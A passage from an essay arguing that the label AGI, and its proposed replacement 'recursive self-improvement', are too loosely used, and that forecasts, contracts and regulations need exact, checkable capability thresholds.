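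Long-running surveys can drop the label AGI, but they need to keep their questions the same so that researchers can compare answers over time. If researchers asked about AGI for ten years and then switched to automated AI research, they couldn't compare the new answers with the old. The Forecasting Research Institute could rename its milestone and keep its results comparable, as long as it kept asking about the same occupations, tasks and costs. A survey that asked only "When will we have AGI?" has less to preserve, since its answers may have changed with the term's meaning.

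Organisations have also written the term AGI into their founding documents and contracts. OpenAI's Charter uses it to define the company's goal. Under its 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to documents reported by The Information. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* calls this definition a category mistake, because a thing's value depends on how much people want it, which can change while the thing stays the same.

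A $100 billion profit threshold is absurd as a description of intelligence. A very popular narrow product could reach it, and a fully general system that its owner gave away might earn nothing. But the two companies needed a condition that a court could check, and profits are much easier to check than breadth. So even where the term AGI had legal force, the companies needed a separate threshold to apply it.

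### The replacement is stretching too

The best argument against retiring AGI is that people would misuse its replacement in the same way. In May 2026, TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* reported that AI companies couldn't say how far they were from recursive self-improvement (RSI). Toner told TechCrunch that using AI tools for AI research isn't enough, since the classic definition is "that there are no humans needed". A month later, an explainer with the same headline, *RSI Is the New AGI*, said the phrase had "erupted on social media" after Anthropic published productivity figures for its human engineers, whose involvement means the figures didn't show RSI in the classic sense.

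AIChief's *RSI*, which retells the TechCrunch article, quotes people who disagree widely about how close RSI is. Doris Xin, founder of the start-up Disarray, thought that with infinite computing power and unlimited time "we are already there". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said RSI was a continuum and that "we aren't quite there yet".

Google's leaders sounded different by the autumn. In October, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to The Random Archivist's personal blog post *2027*. He was describing researchers and models working together on the next models, which Toner wouldn't count as RSI. Two weeks later, Pichai told investors to expect faster progress over the next year because of RSI. Google's research may well have changed between May and October, but the meaning of "RSI" may have changed too.

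Commentators use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) in other ways. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, writes that if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company has largely met its own definition of RSI. But Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI improves, and the company could meet it while people still directed all the research. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, sees a "crude form" of recursive improvement already under way, partly because AI agents help produce the exercises that companies use to train new models. The Indian Express uses the strict definition, which allows no human intervention, and adds that many people consider RSI a key indicator of AGI, though the meanings of both terms are disputed.

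Writers who want to be clear now add adjectives, so that thezvi refers to "fully strong recursive self-improvement".

This shows that changing the label isn't enough. But it doesn't show that all replacements are equally bad, because some of them have conditions attached. Cotra's "parity", for example, is the second of three stages on the path to automated research, which AIChief describes:

- At adequacy, AI can do research with no people involved, even if it does it worse or less efficiently.
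- At parity, a team made up only of AIs does research as well as one made up only of people.
- At supremacy, AIs alone do better than AIs and people working together.

Cotra wrote that she wouldn't be totally shocked if AI had already reached adequacy. At that stage, a company could truthfully claim research "with no humans needed" while its human researchers were still much better than its AI. She expected parity to speed up progress massively and lead to supremacy within another year. Someone who says only "RSI" could mean any of these three milestones, and a forecaster would draw a different conclusion from each.

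### A loose word and exact thresholds

It seems best to keep AGI as a loose name for breadth of ability and to stop using it alone in forecasts and commitments. "People who take AGI seriously" is clear enough in conversation, but anyone forecasting "AGI by 2030" should say what the AI has to do, how well, compared with whom, and at what cost. For example, they might forecast that by the end of 2030 a publicly sold system will do better than nine out of ten accountants at 90% of their tasks, without costing more than they do. This is a much smaller claim than AGI, but we could check whether it was true.

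Regulators need this precision. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks METR's findings make it more urgent to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. A law that restricted "RSI" without defining it might cover every company whose programmers use a chatbot, or it might cover no company at all. The law would also have to specify who judges whether a threshold has been met, since METR and Anthropic read the same written threshold differently, even though they knew which facts they disagreed about.

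An exact threshold can measure something other than what people care about. Notes from the Circus quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test". ARC-AGI-3 had this weakness when used as a warning of AGI. It was precise, Astra reached 99.9% within six months, and the people who built it still didn't think AGI had arrived. Forecasters can reduce this risk by using several thresholds, and a loose word like AGI remains useful for discussing what none of them measures.

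Growth thresholds can't replace the label AGI for this purpose. If a company promised a reproduction number above 1 by 2030 instead of AGI, it would be replacing a vague statement about what its AI could do with an exact one about how its research was speeding up. Investors might prefer that, but a hospital deciding whether to train more nurses would still need to know what the AI could do.
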